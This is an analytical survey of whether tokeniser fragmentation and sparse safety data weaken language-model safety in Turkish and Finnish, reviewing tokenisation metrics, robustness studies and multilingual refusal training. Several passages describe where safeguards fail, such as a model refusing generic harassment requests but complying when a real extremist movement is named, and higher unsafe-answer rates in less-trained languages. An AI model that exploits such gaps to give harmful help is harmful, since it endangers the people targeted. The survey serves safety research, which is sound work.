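Concern about these differences began with the price of using language models. Companies usually charge by the token, and in May 2023 two groups worked out how this affected what users of other languages paid.

Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenisers on FLORES-200. With the tokeniser that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, Italian needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times, and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times. Even Portuguese, which came closest to English, needed about 50% more. They noted that extra tokens also slow a model's responses and reduce the amount of text it can process at once.

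In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared the number of tokens needed for the same sentences in 22 languages and found differences of up to five times. They counted tokens per sentence rather than per word, partly because many of the languages had no program that could identify words. Languages in the Latin alphabet needed the fewest tokens, and languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed the most. ChatGPT's limit at the time was 4,096 tokens, which left no room in the prompt for even one worked example with most of the Telugu and Amharic news articles in one summarisation test.

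By this standard, Turkish and Finnish are moderately fragmented. A parity of 1.4 is far below Shan's 15, so an argument that fragmentation weakens safety in Turkish cannot rely on the most extreme cases.

Scarce training data does not fully explain fragmentation, because languages still differ when tokenisers are trained on equal amounts of text. Ahia and colleagues found such differences after training tokenisers on parallel text in languages with different scripts. Arnett and colleagues later trained about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages, each on 300 megabytes of text in a single language, so that languages did not compete for vocabulary entries. Token counts for the same content still varied widely. The proportion of spaces in a language's text, which limits what BPE can join, explained about 16% of the variation by itself. Adding average token length and the overlap between training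 and test text raised this to about 30%.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) proposes another way to separate the effect of scarce data from that of grammar. It divides the fertility of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia with little text online, by that of Turkish. Because the two languages build words in much the same way, the paper treats the ratio as the penalty for having little data. However, Bashkir is written in Cyrillic, whose letters take two bytes each, so the ratio also includes any penalty for the script.

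### Boundary alignment

Fertility and parity count tokens without considering where the cuts fall. Boundary alignment compares the cuts with the morpheme boundaries inside each word, and has two parts:

precision = cuts at a morpheme boundary ÷ all cuts

recall = cuts at a morpheme boundary ÷ all morpheme boundaries

*Evlerimizden* has three internal boundaries, after *ev*, *ler* and *imiz*. The small BPE vocabulary in the previous section produced the second split in the table.

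| Split of *evlerimizden* | Tokens | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ev, ler, imiz, den | 4 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| evler, i, m, i, z, de, n | 7 | 2/6 | 2/3 |
| evle, rimizden | 2 | 0/1 | 0/3 |
| twelve single letters | 12 | 3/11 | 3/3 |
| evlerimizden | 1 | no cuts | 0/3 |

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. Splitting a word into single letters, for example, guarantees perfect recall because it cuts between every pair of adjacent letters. Researchers therefore often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 1 for the first split and 0.43 for the single letters.

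The definitions also vary between papers. Altinok counts the end of the word as a boundary, which every tokeniser gets right, so the split into *evle* and *rimizden* has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/4 even though its only cut inside the word is wrong.

The best-known tool is MorphScore. The original version, described in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), checked one boundary in each word. A tokeniser scored 1 if it cut there, regardless of other cuts, and 0 if it did not. A tokeniser that split every word into letters would therefore have scored perfectly. Words left whole were not counted. The newer version, used in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, also calculates precision, but divides a word into at most three parts. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026) reports the criticism that this misses many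 boundaries between suffixes, which are especially common in Turkish. For example, the newer version can check at most two of the three boundaries in *evlerimizden*. The finding that Gemma 3 and Llama 3 cut Turkish words at about half of their morpheme boundaries is therefore least reliable for the longest words, where fragmentation should matter most.

Suffix recall, an alternative designed for Turkish, is the proportion of suffixes that come out as tokens of their own. It is stricter because the tokeniser must get both ends of the suffix right. The seven-token split in the table finds two of the three boundaries but isolates none of the three suffixes, so its suffix recall is zero.

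All these measures need a reference list of correct boundaries, and sometimes the correct boundary depends on the word's meaning. *Evlerinden* can mean "from your houses", with a boundary after *evler*, or "from their houses", with one after *evleri*. If the list gives words in isolation, its compilers have to choose one of these boundaries.

Splitting words in better places can require more tokens. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a Turkish tokeniser that learns to split words into morphemes. It has the worst fertility of the group, at 1.90 tokens per word, compared with 1.48 to 1.56 for ordinary tokenisers trained on Turkish. However, 57% of the distinct tokens it uses are real Turkish morphemes or words, compared with about a third for the ordinary ones.

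Rare tokens have no equally established measure. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) includes average token rank. To calculate it, a researcher numbers the vocabulary entries from most to least frequent in a text, then averages those numbers over all the tokens in the text. A high average means the text contains more uncommon tokens. But the ranks reflect only the text the researcher examines. To know whether *rimizden* appeared often enough in training for a model to learn it, a researcher would have to count it in the model's training text, which most developers do not publish.

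## Whether fragmentation makes models worse at Turkish and Finnish

Language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages than in English, even on tasks unrelated to safety. Many of these languages also have less training text, so to isolate the effect of splitting, researchers have to keep the language and training data fixed and change only how the text is tokenised. They have done this for Turkish, mostly with small models, but there is less evidence for Finnish.

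### Fertility and accuracy across languages

Part of the case that fragmentation does harm rests on correlations. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested 11 models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 16 African languages. The questions cover five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. OpenAI has not published the tokeniser of its o1 model, which left ten models whose fertility they could measure. For each model and subject they fitted a straight line:

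accuracy = a + b × fertility

A negative slope, b, means accuracy falls as words break into more tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, the line was 0.953 − 0.185 × fertility, which predicts 58% accuracy at two tokens per word and 40% at three.

All 50 slopes were negative. Twenty-four were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for running 50 tests. Fertility explained between 0% and 52% of the variation in accuracy.

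The 50-out-of-50 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the regressions are far from independent. They share the same languages and questions, and different tokenisers tend to split the same languages heavily. Ten of the 12 slopes that remained significant after the correction come from four smaller open models (Aya 23, Phi-4, Pixtral and Qwen 2.5 32B). None of the 12 comes from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1.

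The closest fit, at 52%, is for Aya 23 on elementary mathematics. Its average score across the African languages was 25.8%, and guessing gives 25%. A model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose as fertility rises, so something else probably explains the slope. The published statistics are consistent only if each line was fitted to 17 languages instead of 16. If the extra language is English, where Aya scored 42% and words rarely split, that one point could account for much of the slope.

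The larger problem is that a shortage of training text could explain both the high fertility and the low accuracy, as Lundin and colleagues acknowledge. Turkish and Finnish have much more text than most of these languages, so we can't assume the slopes apply to them.

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* tries to separate these causes by comparing agglutinative languages with fusional ones, in which a single ending often has several functions (the -s of "walks" marks person, number and tense together). Performance was better on fusional languages in a reanalysis of an older model of 50 languages and in benchmark scores from five multilingual models. Fusional languages also had lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next token, among 1,989 very small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. These small models had matching numbers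 of training tokens, so a plain shortage of data did not seem to explain the gap.

The paper then tests three explanations. In a sample of 22 languages, agglutinative languages had better boundary alignment, 66.3% against 53.3%, and alignment did not predict perplexity, which is evidence against blaming badly placed cuts. Token counts did not predict perplexity either, and agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same text. How evenly a tokeniser uses its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for language type.

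The explanation that held up was the way researchers measure data. Some languages need more bytes than English for the same content, so a megabyte of their text contains less information. When developers scaled the training text to allow for this, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer significant. (The paper gives p = 0.077, but its t-value of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.24.)

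This is good evidence that long suffix chains do not in themselves make a language hard to model. It is weaker evidence about the tokenisers that Turkish and Finnish speakers encounter. Each tokeniser in the study served a single language, whereas much of the fragmentation of Turkish in commercial models comes from sharing a vocabulary with other languages. The averages also hide a large gap between Turkish, which had an alignment of 59%, and English, which had 78%, although Hungarian reached 74%. Finnish was not in the sample.

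### The same text in different tokens

A tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. *Evler* could be split into *ev* and *ler*, or into *e*, *vl* and *er*, if all those strings are in the vocabulary. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave models these alternative splits, changing the tokens but not the text. They started from Zheng and colleagues' (2025) finding that models perform surprisingly well on unusual splits of English.

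The study tested three models in 27 languages on six benchmarks, including reading comprehension, school science and arithmetic. It re-tokenised the whole prompt except for a fixed system instruction, splitting the text either at random or into single characters.

| Model | Average score with the usual split | Relative drop with random splits | Relative drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
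| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

These drops are relative, so Llama lost roughly 15 points rather than 24.

Neither Turkish nor Finnish is among the 27 languages. The closest are Hungarian, which is related to Finnish, and Basque, which is also agglutinative.

Random splits usually produce more tokens, and the extra length might have caused the losses. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only alternative splits that were at most 5% longer than usual. Accuracy stayed almost the same in English (88.0% and 87.9%) and rose slightly in French. Length can't explain the losses in Hungarian, which fell from 78.9% to 71.1%, the largest drop in points of the 24 languages compared, or in Basque, which fell from 45.6% to 41.1%.

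The experiment measures how moving away from the usual split affects a model's Hungarian. The model learned Hungarian from that split, so every alternative is unfamiliar, including any that matches the morphemes better. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the usual split harmed the model's Hungarian to begin with.

The result may still matter for ordinary text, because adding a suffix often changes how a tokeniser splits the stem. Llama 3.2's split of *saatteki*, for example, has no token for *saat* "hour". A Turkish speaker can therefore give a model an unfamiliar split of a familiar stem just by using ordinary grammar. This happens less in English, where most common words are single tokens.

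Ghosh and Jyothi also state that languages with more fragmentation are more sensitive to unusual splits, but the evidence for this is mixed. They used regressions within each language to test whether a model is more likely to fail on questions whose usual split is already fragmented. The association was strong in English and Chinese (coefficients of −1.11 and −0.97) but weak in Italian and Basque (−0.15 and −0.14). Basque is a suffixing language, so we would expect a strong association there if fragmentation were what made such languages fragile.

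Some of the most fragmented languages show the opposite pattern because their usual split is already close to the alternatives. Qwen's tokeniser splits Telugu almost into single characters, for example, and accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 41.0% with the alternative splits. The main analysis therefore leaves out Telugu and eight similar languages.

Ghosh and Jyothi tried to make Qwen 3 8B less sensitive to the split by fine-tuning it on 1,116 English science questions with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the most successful version, each question appeared 30 times, split in various ways. Average accuracy across all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual split and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative drop barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so the model got better at science questions but stayed just as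 sensitive to the split. Ghosh and Jyothi nevertheless call this an effective mitigation. Most of the gain came from repetition, since training on 30 copies of each question in the usual split raised accuracy to 81.2% with the usual split and 73.7% with random ones.

### Reassembling words from pieces

One hypothesis is that models cope with unusual splits by putting words back together in their early layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer can add information from earlier tokens to a token's representation. After the first few layers, the representation of a word's last token could include information from the earlier pieces and stand for the whole word. Later layers would then treat *ev*, *ler* and *den* much as they would treat a single token for *evlerden*.

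If this is right, the number of pieces should matter little as long as the sequence appeared often enough in training for the model to learn its meaning. Models should handle common words well under almost any consistent split. Problems should occur mainly with rare combinations, such as a stem with an unusual chain of suffixes, and larger models should handle these better because they can store more combinations.

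The tests of alternative splits partly support this view. English, with the most training text, is among the most stable languages. The relative drop was also smaller in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 than in the 4-billion version, at 10.8% versus 14.6% on reading comprehension and 16.2% versus 21.1% on arithmetic. The size comparison is only indirect support, since a larger model might be more robust for many other reasons.

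Reassembly is also incomplete. In another experiment, Ghosh and Jyothi had models match sentences with their translations by comparing the final layer's representation of each sentence's last token. If the model had fully reassembled the words by then, how they were split into tokens should have made no difference. But accuracy fell in all three models when the split changed, and it fell most in the European languages with plenty of text, which had scored highest before the change.

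How a word is split also seems to affect how likely a model is to write it. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025), which found that giving a string its own vocabulary entry, rather than spelling it in two tokens, can raise the probability a model assigns to it by up to 17 times. Unlike most work in this area, the experiment isolates cause and effect. But it measures how readily a model produces a string, and a model may understand words it seldom writes.

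### Turkish models with different tokenisers

The most direct test is to train several models on the same Turkish text with different tokenisers. Altinok did this with BERT-style models, which are small and analyse text instead of generating it. The tokenisers used WordPiece, with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 entries built from samples of about 5, 20 or 80 gigabytes. The figures below are for the largest sample. In the inference test, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The parsing score is the share of words that the model links correctly to the rest of the sentence.

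| Vocabulary | Fertility | Inference | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6.6 | 76% | 91% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 80% | 92% | 66% |
| 20,000 | 2.3 | 82% | 92% | 65% |
| 32,000 | 1.7 | 82% | 92% | 66% |
| 52,000 | 1.4 | 83% | 93% | 68% |
| 128,000 | 1.2 | 82% | 92% | 68% |

With a vocabulary of 2,000 entries, the tokeniser splits most words nearly into letters, yet the model scores only seven points lower on inference than the best one. Reducing fertility below about 2.3 tokens per word barely improves inference and adds perhaps three points in parsing. Multilingual tokenisers such as GPT-4o's have a fertility of about 2.3 on Turkish. If the results from these small models apply to larger ones, the extra tokens do little harm to a model's comprehension of Turkish, although a multilingual tokeniser with the same fertility may split words in worse places.

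Even the seven points may overstate the effect. According to Altinok, every model trained for a million steps on sequences of 128 tokens. A model whose tokeniser needs more tokens per word would then have seen less Turkish text. (The training times fit this poorly, at 74 hours for the smallest vocabulary and 34 for the largest, so the models may not have had equal numbers of steps after all.)

Altinok recommends a vocabulary of 32,000 to 52,000 entries for general use, nearer the lower end for grammatical analysis and the upper end for finding names. The general range seems reasonable, but the scores vary too erratically to support the advice for specific tasks. Scores for finding names show no clear trend with vocabulary size. On a test of sentence similarity, models whose tokenisers were trained on the 20-gigabyte sample scored 0.66 with 2,000 entries, 0.17 with 52,000 and 0.53 with 128,000.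 On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, none of Altinok's models scored above 0.13, compared with 0.42 for BERTurk, an existing Turkish model. Altinok's models were too weak at that task to show whether tokenisation affects it.

The evidence on where tokenisers split words is no clearer. Altinok argues that better boundary alignment goes with better grammatical analysis. But the 52,000-entry vocabularies did best at parsing and had the lowest average alignment of the four sizes in the summary, with an F1 score of 0.61 against 0.68 for 32,000 entries. The alignment figures are also hard to reconcile with the fertility figures. For one 128,000-entry tokeniser, the fertility table gives 1.15 tokens per word, while the alignment tables show it splitting test words into as many as 18 tokens, practically letter by letter.

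Earlier Turkish comparisons, which Altinok summarises, disagree with one another. Erkaya and Güngör (2023) built a tokeniser that keeps suffixes whole and found small but consistent gains in tagging parts of speech, recognising names and answering questions. Toraman and colleagues (2023) found that BPE and WordPiece performed slightly better than a morpheme-based tokeniser. In experiments by Kaya and Tantuğ (2024), larger vocabularies improved name recognition and question answering, but the benefit levelled off between 128,000 and 256,000 entries. Adding grammatical tags to the morphemes generally made results worse, because it lengthened the text and their models could read only 512 tokens at once.

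Results for other languages are just as mixed. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* reviews work in which splitting words at morpheme boundaries helped in Latvian and Uyghur but not in Kazakh, Czech or German. For Korean, the reviewed work includes both results.

The choice of tokeniser can still matter. Meister cites Rust and colleagues (2021), who replaced multilingual tokenisers with single-language ones and saw improvements in nearly every task and language. The tokeniser mattered about as much as a language's share of the training data. Meister also cites Ali and colleagues (2024), who changed only the tokeniser between models and found that it affected performance considerably, but that neither fertility nor parity reliably predicted which tokeniser would do better.

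Meister's own experiments suggest why a single measure fails. They varied only the tokeniser's training data, learning algorithm and rule for the initial split into words. Measures of how tokens are distributed correlated with how well a model learned to predict text, with rank correlations of up to 0.80. Accuracy on particular tasks was linked to more specific properties, such as how the tokeniser groups the digits of a number. Fertility alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do in Turkish.

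### Building words in Turkish and Finnish

Ismayilzada and colleagues ran the one detailed test that covers both languages. They gave models a word root and a shuffled list of suffixes and asked them to build the correct word. In a second task, the models judged whether finished words were valid. The Turkish words had one to seven suffixes and came from student essays, and the Finnish words had one to six and came from web pages. Each root also had an invented counterpart, a plausible string that doesn't exist in the language, with the real root given as its definition. Two native speakers per language did a sample of the same tasks.

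GPT-4, the best of the models, was far behind the speakers at building words.

| Language | Roots | GPT-4's shortfall in building words | Shortfall in consistent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | real | 43 points | 19 points |
| Turkish | invented | 51 points | 47 points |
| Finnish | real | 41 points | 9 points |
| Finnish | invented | 49 points | 25 points |

The last column counts a model as right only if it judges every arrangement of the same suffixes correctly. In Turkish, GPT-4's accuracy at building words dropped almost to zero with the longest chains of suffixes, while the human speakers did about equally well at every length. Models did up to 20% better when given the suffixes in the right order, so part of the difficulty was working out the order.

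GPT-4's mistakes suggest that it favoured words it had seen before. With real Turkish roots, 31% of its wrong answers were ungrammatical, but 67% contained suffixes that were not on the list, so it often produced a valid word other than the one requested. With invented roots, where no familiar word was available, 79% of its wrong answers were ungrammatical.

To test whether tokenisation caused this, Ismayilzada and colleagues repeated the Turkish task, listing the pieces into which GPT-4's own tokeniser splits the finished word instead of its morphemes. Performance hardly changed, and they suggest that tokenisation may not be the underlying problem. I would not put much weight on this result, because only the list in the prompt changed, and GPT-4's input and output still went through the same tokeniser.

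The models in this test date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how well current models build Turkish or Finnish words.

### Many tokens, bad cuts or rare tokens

Of the three problems called fragmentation, a high token count has the weakest support as a cause of poor understanding. Altinok's models did about equally well on inference at 2.3 tokens per word and at 1.2. More tokens do add cost and delay, but those are a different kind of harm.

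Splitting words in the wrong places may make models somewhat worse. Turkish tokenisers that keep suffixes intact have brought small gains in one study and none in another, which suggests that misplaced splits are not a major obstacle.

The strongest evidence concerns tokens, or sequences of tokens, that are rare in a model's training data. The most extreme examples come from some simpler models that Altinok trained without a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. One treated every Turkish word as a single token, which gives the lowest possible fertility and no misplaced cuts. Many words in the test had never appeared in training with exactly those suffixes, so the model could not recognise them. It labelled about 60% of parts of speech correctly, while a model reading single letters got 92% right. In recognising names, the whole-word model scored about 0.50, the letter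 model 0.70 and the morpheme model 0.75. The morpheme model probably did well because each suffix appears so often in training.

Models do worse in Hungarian when words are split in unfamiliar ways, even if the splits are the same length, and GPT-4 struggles with invented roots. Both results fit this explanation, though neither rules out that where words are split also matters. Rarity also depends on the amount of training text, so in Turkish and Finnish any harm to understanding is likely to be small for everyday words. It should be greater for unusual stems with long chains of suffixes, especially in smaller models.

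## How far safety training data reaches these languages

The argument's third premise is that safety training reaches Turkish and Finnish less than it reaches English. This was clearly true of public training data until late 2026. It is harder to check for commercial models because few developers have published which languages their safety data covers. Cross-lingual transfer could also partly make up for a shortage of data in these languages.

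Coverage can mean the number of examples, the number of tokens or the content of the examples. The number of examples determines how often a model is trained on a Turkish refusal. The number of tokens, which fragmentation increases, determines how much of a fixed training budget those examples use. Content is harder to count. It includes whether the requests sound like something a Turkish speaker would type, and whether they mention the groups, laws and slurs that matter in Turkey. A data set machine-translated from English can contain many Turkish examples without covering anything specific to Turkey.

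### Public data sets and developers' disclosures

Most research papers on safety, like most safety data sets, cover only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from computational linguistics conferences and workshops. In 2024, 118 safety papers covered English alone and 35 covered at least one other language. Turkish and Finnish both appear in the count, but even Chinese, the most studied language after English, had only about a tenth as many papers as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

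Projects to fill gaps in safety training data, including RefusEU, have mostly covered other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for Hindi, Thai, Tibetan, Singapore English and several Southeast Asian languages. Turkish and Finnish may be overlooked because they have too much text to attract low-resource projects and too few speakers to come first when a company adds languages.

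The main exception is MSafeTemp, released in October 2026. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built its training set by expanding 2,000 English prompts into 1,473,095 prompts in 44 languages, including Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian, Estonian and Korean. They expanded another 500 English prompts in the same way for testing.

Much less is known about commercial models. Yong and colleagues reviewed 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in several languages, and the rest mentioned neither. The count dates from May 2025, so it excludes system cards for models released in 2026. An omission is also weak evidence, since a developer may have Turkish refusals in its training data without reporting them.

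The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, describes how developers are beginning to test models in several languages for dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. The brief is about testing, and a developer can test a model in Turkish without having trained it on any refusals in Turkish.

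### Translated templates and case endings

Language models often decline to translate harmful prompts, which makes it hard to produce safety data automatically. Neuwinger and colleagues got round this by first removing the harmful words. For example, a request for a message urging students to bully a classmate becomes a template about a GROUP joining in an ACTIVITY against a VICTIM. A model translates the template, which is harmless by itself, and then fills the slots in the target language. Each English prompt yields up to 15 harmful versions per language. Filling the same template with harmless words produces innocent requests with similar wording. Training on these teaches a model not to refuse everything that resembles a harmful prompt.

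In English, a program could fill the slots by pasting in words, because any city name can follow "in" unchanged. This fails in Turkish and Finnish, where the inserted word needs a case ending whose form depends on the word.

| Meaning | Filler | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
| "from", Turkish | Ankara | *Ankara'dan* |
| | İzmir | *İzmir'den* |
| | Sinop | *Sinop'tan* |
| "in", Finnish | Turku | *Turussa* |
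| | Helsinki | *Helsingissä* |
| | Tampere | *Tampereella* |

A Turkish template with a fixed *-den* would be right only for İzmir. A Finnish template with a fixed *-ssa* would be wrong for all three cities, because Turku loses its k, Helsinki changes its k to g and takes *-ssä*, and Tampere takes a different case. A template could avoid the problem with a phrase like *Turku-nimisessä kaupungissa* "in a city named Turku", but people seldom write that way. Most names in such prompts would appear without their endings, so the model would be trained on different tokens from the ones users produce.

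Neuwinger and colleagues found that pasting in fillers produced ungrammatical prompts in many languages, and they mention Korean particles and Slavic and Baltic case endings. So they had a model, Gemma 4 31B, write each complete prompt around the filler it had chosen. They also tried checking the grammar with a language model, but stopped after an audit in German found that most of the errors it flagged were not errors.

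The table below counts the fillers in six languages, including those in the test prompts. One prompt can contain several.

| Language | Fillers in harmful prompts | Fillers in harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87,602 | 12,062 |
| Turkish | 86,645 | 10,853 |
| Finnish | 85,757 | 7,184 |
| Korean | 81,968 | 7,518 |
| Estonian | 73,710 | 7,072 |
| Hungarian | 68,107 | 7,999 |

Turkish and Finnish have almost as many harmful fillers as English, so the gap nearly disappears when measured by number of harmful examples. But Finnish has 40% fewer harmless fillers. Another language model rejected about half of all harmless candidates, and apparently rejected more of them in Finnish. A model trained on fewer harmless examples may learn to refuse too readily.

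Case endings also make the Finnish fillers look more varied than they are. In the harmful prompts, the number of distinct fillers divided by the total is 0.71 for Finnish and 0.66 for English, but *talossa* "in the house" and *talosta* "from the house" count as two different fillers. When Neuwinger and colleagues cut every word to its first five letters, the ratio fell to 0.48 for Finnish, the lowest of the 44 languages, and only to 0.63 for English. The true figure for Finnish is probably between 0.48 and 0.71, since cutting words short also merges unrelated compounds that start with the same five letters.

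No human has rated the Turkish or Finnish prompts in the published study. Safety experts rated samples in 11 languages, none of them agglutinative, and scored their naturalness 4.43 out of 5 on average. Averages by language ranged from 3.38 for Greek to 4.99 for English, so the overall average is weak evidence of how natural the prompts are in unrated languages. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

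### Local harms

Translation also limits which harms a data set contains. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in Southeast Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western habits. Translating English safety data would never produce this use of the word. Tests often miss culture-specific harms too, according to Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks relevant to multilingual safety.

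To add local content, Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma write a "cultural card" for nearly every language, listing groups, organisations, historical events and sensitive topics. A second model checked the cards, and the researchers reviewed only the cards for a few languages they knew. They then rewrote some prompts around entries from the cards, producing 97,120 localised prompts.

In a comparison across 12 languages, local fillers caused models to give unsafe answers about as often as generic ones did, but to different requests. Of the failures that occurred with only one type of filler, about 45% occurred with the local type. In one German example, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, refused five generic requests to organise harassment but complied when the request named a real extremist movement. A better tokeniser would not fix a failure like this, because the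 model lacks training on the local reference.

### Token budgets and length limits

Extra tokens reduce the number of examples that fit into a fixed budget. Suppose a developer sets aside 10 million tokens for safety training in each language, and an English example takes 200 tokens. For Turkish, the table uses a token parity of 1.4, which is close to the measured values for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. For Finnish, it uses the earlier estimate of 1.7.

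| | English | Turkish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per example | 200 | 280 | 340 |
| Examples in 10 million tokens | 50,000 | about 35,700 | about 29,400 |
| Content of 512 tokens, in English tokens | 512 | about 366 | about 301 |

A budget of 10 million tokens is realistic. The main training run for MSafeTemp had 3,543 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, or at most about 1.86 billion tokens in total. Safety data made up 26.5% of the mixture. Splitting that share evenly among 44 languages gives each about 11 million tokens.

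The loss of examples would be easy to avoid. Adding 7 million tokens, less than half a percent of the run, would bring the Finnish set back to 50,000 examples. Developers can also set the number of examples per language instead of the number of tokens, as Krasnodębska and colleagues did in RefusEU, which has 2,889 training examples in every language. A smaller set is also not necessarily less effective. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered preference pairs worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

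A length limit could do more damage, because cutting off the end of a long training example may remove the refusal and keep only the harmful request. With a limit of 512 tokens, this could happen with long jailbreak prompts, and more often in Finnish than in English. The MSafeTemp run's limit of 4,096 tokens leaves room for Finnish text equivalent to about 2,400 tokens of English, so truncation should rarely matter there.

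### How training weighs a longer refusal

Fragmentation could also change how much a model learns from each example. Training a model to imitate example answers means adjusting it to reduce its loss. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and the loss on an answer is the sum over its tokens. Neuwinger and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens, so the tokens in the user's prompt add nothing to the loss, however many there are.

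Take a batch with one refusal in English (40 tokens) and the same refusal in Finnish (68 tokens, at a parity of 1.7). Call their total losses E and F. There are two common ways to average them:

per token: (E + F) ÷ (40 + 68)

per example: (E ÷ 40 + F ÷ 68) ÷ 2

With the first method, the Finnish refusal supplies 63% of the tokens but does not necessarily have 63% of the influence. The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the losses on the pieces add up to the loss on the whole word. If the first piece makes the rest easy to guess, the later pieces add very little to that loss. When E and F are equal, the two refusals have equal influence.

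The second method divides F by a larger number than E, so if E and F are equal, the Finnish refusal has 40/68, or 59%, of the influence of the English one. Fragmentation could therefore weaken Finnish safety training when a developer averages per example, but this is arithmetic and not an experimental result. Developers could cancel the effect by giving Finnish examples more weight.

Both RefusEU and MSafeTemp also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs. For each answer it calculates a gain, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss for a pair is

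−log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

where β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The standard version uses the probability of the whole answer and does not divide by its length, so the number of tokens has no direct effect.

The opening of a refusal may matter more than its length, because each token a model writes affects what follows. A model that has written "I can't" will most likely go on to refuse, while one that has written "Sure, here" will most likely give a harmful answer. If the first token or two largely determine whether the model refuses, safety training mainly has to change those tokens. An English refusal often opens with "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Finnish can also put the negation first, as in *En voi auttaa* "I can't help". In the Turkish *Bu konuda yardımcı olamam* "I can't help with this", the negation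 is a suffix inside the last word, and the first two words could equally begin a helpful answer. Splitting an opening word into short, common pieces might make the opening even less decisive, since a first piece that also begins many other words leaves more continuations open.

Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on Turkish or Finnish refusals. Turkish refusals can also begin with *Üzgünüm* "I'm sorry", which makes the refusal clear at once. Some models refuse in English, so the issue doesn't arise. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always answered harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", whatever the language of the question. It gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in any of the 12 languages tested.

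### Transfer from English

RefusEU gives the most detailed evidence on whether refusals transfer between languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove refusals, so any refusals after training had to come largely from the new data. They trained these models using DPO on different sets of languages. The last two columns below give the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gave harmful help, averaged over the six languages they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

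| Training data | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| Eleven languages, without English | 31,779 | 2.89% | 2.86% |
| All 12 languages, equally | 34,668 | 5.98% | 0.77% |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in both models. The larger model still gave harmful answers to an average of 9.06% of requests, compared with 0.77% after training on all 12 languages. With English-only training, its rate varied widely by language and was 2.12% in Polish and 19.80% in Slovenian.

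Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough. This seems right for the 70B model, but the balanced set also had 12 times as many examples. A fairer test would have compared 34,668 English examples with 34,668 examples spread over 12 languages. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the added languages rather than the added data.

The 8B model shows the opposite pattern. The paper states that the balanced data gave the lowest rates for both models, but in its own results balanced training did worst of the four for the 8B model in these six languages. A likely reason is that the 8B model switched languages after English-only training, having apparently learned to refuse in English. The share of its answers in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model kept answering in the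 user's language almost every time, so it had to apply what it had learned from English refusals when writing in languages such as Slovenian. An English refusal still withholds the harmful help, but it is a poor answer for someone who reads only Slovenian.

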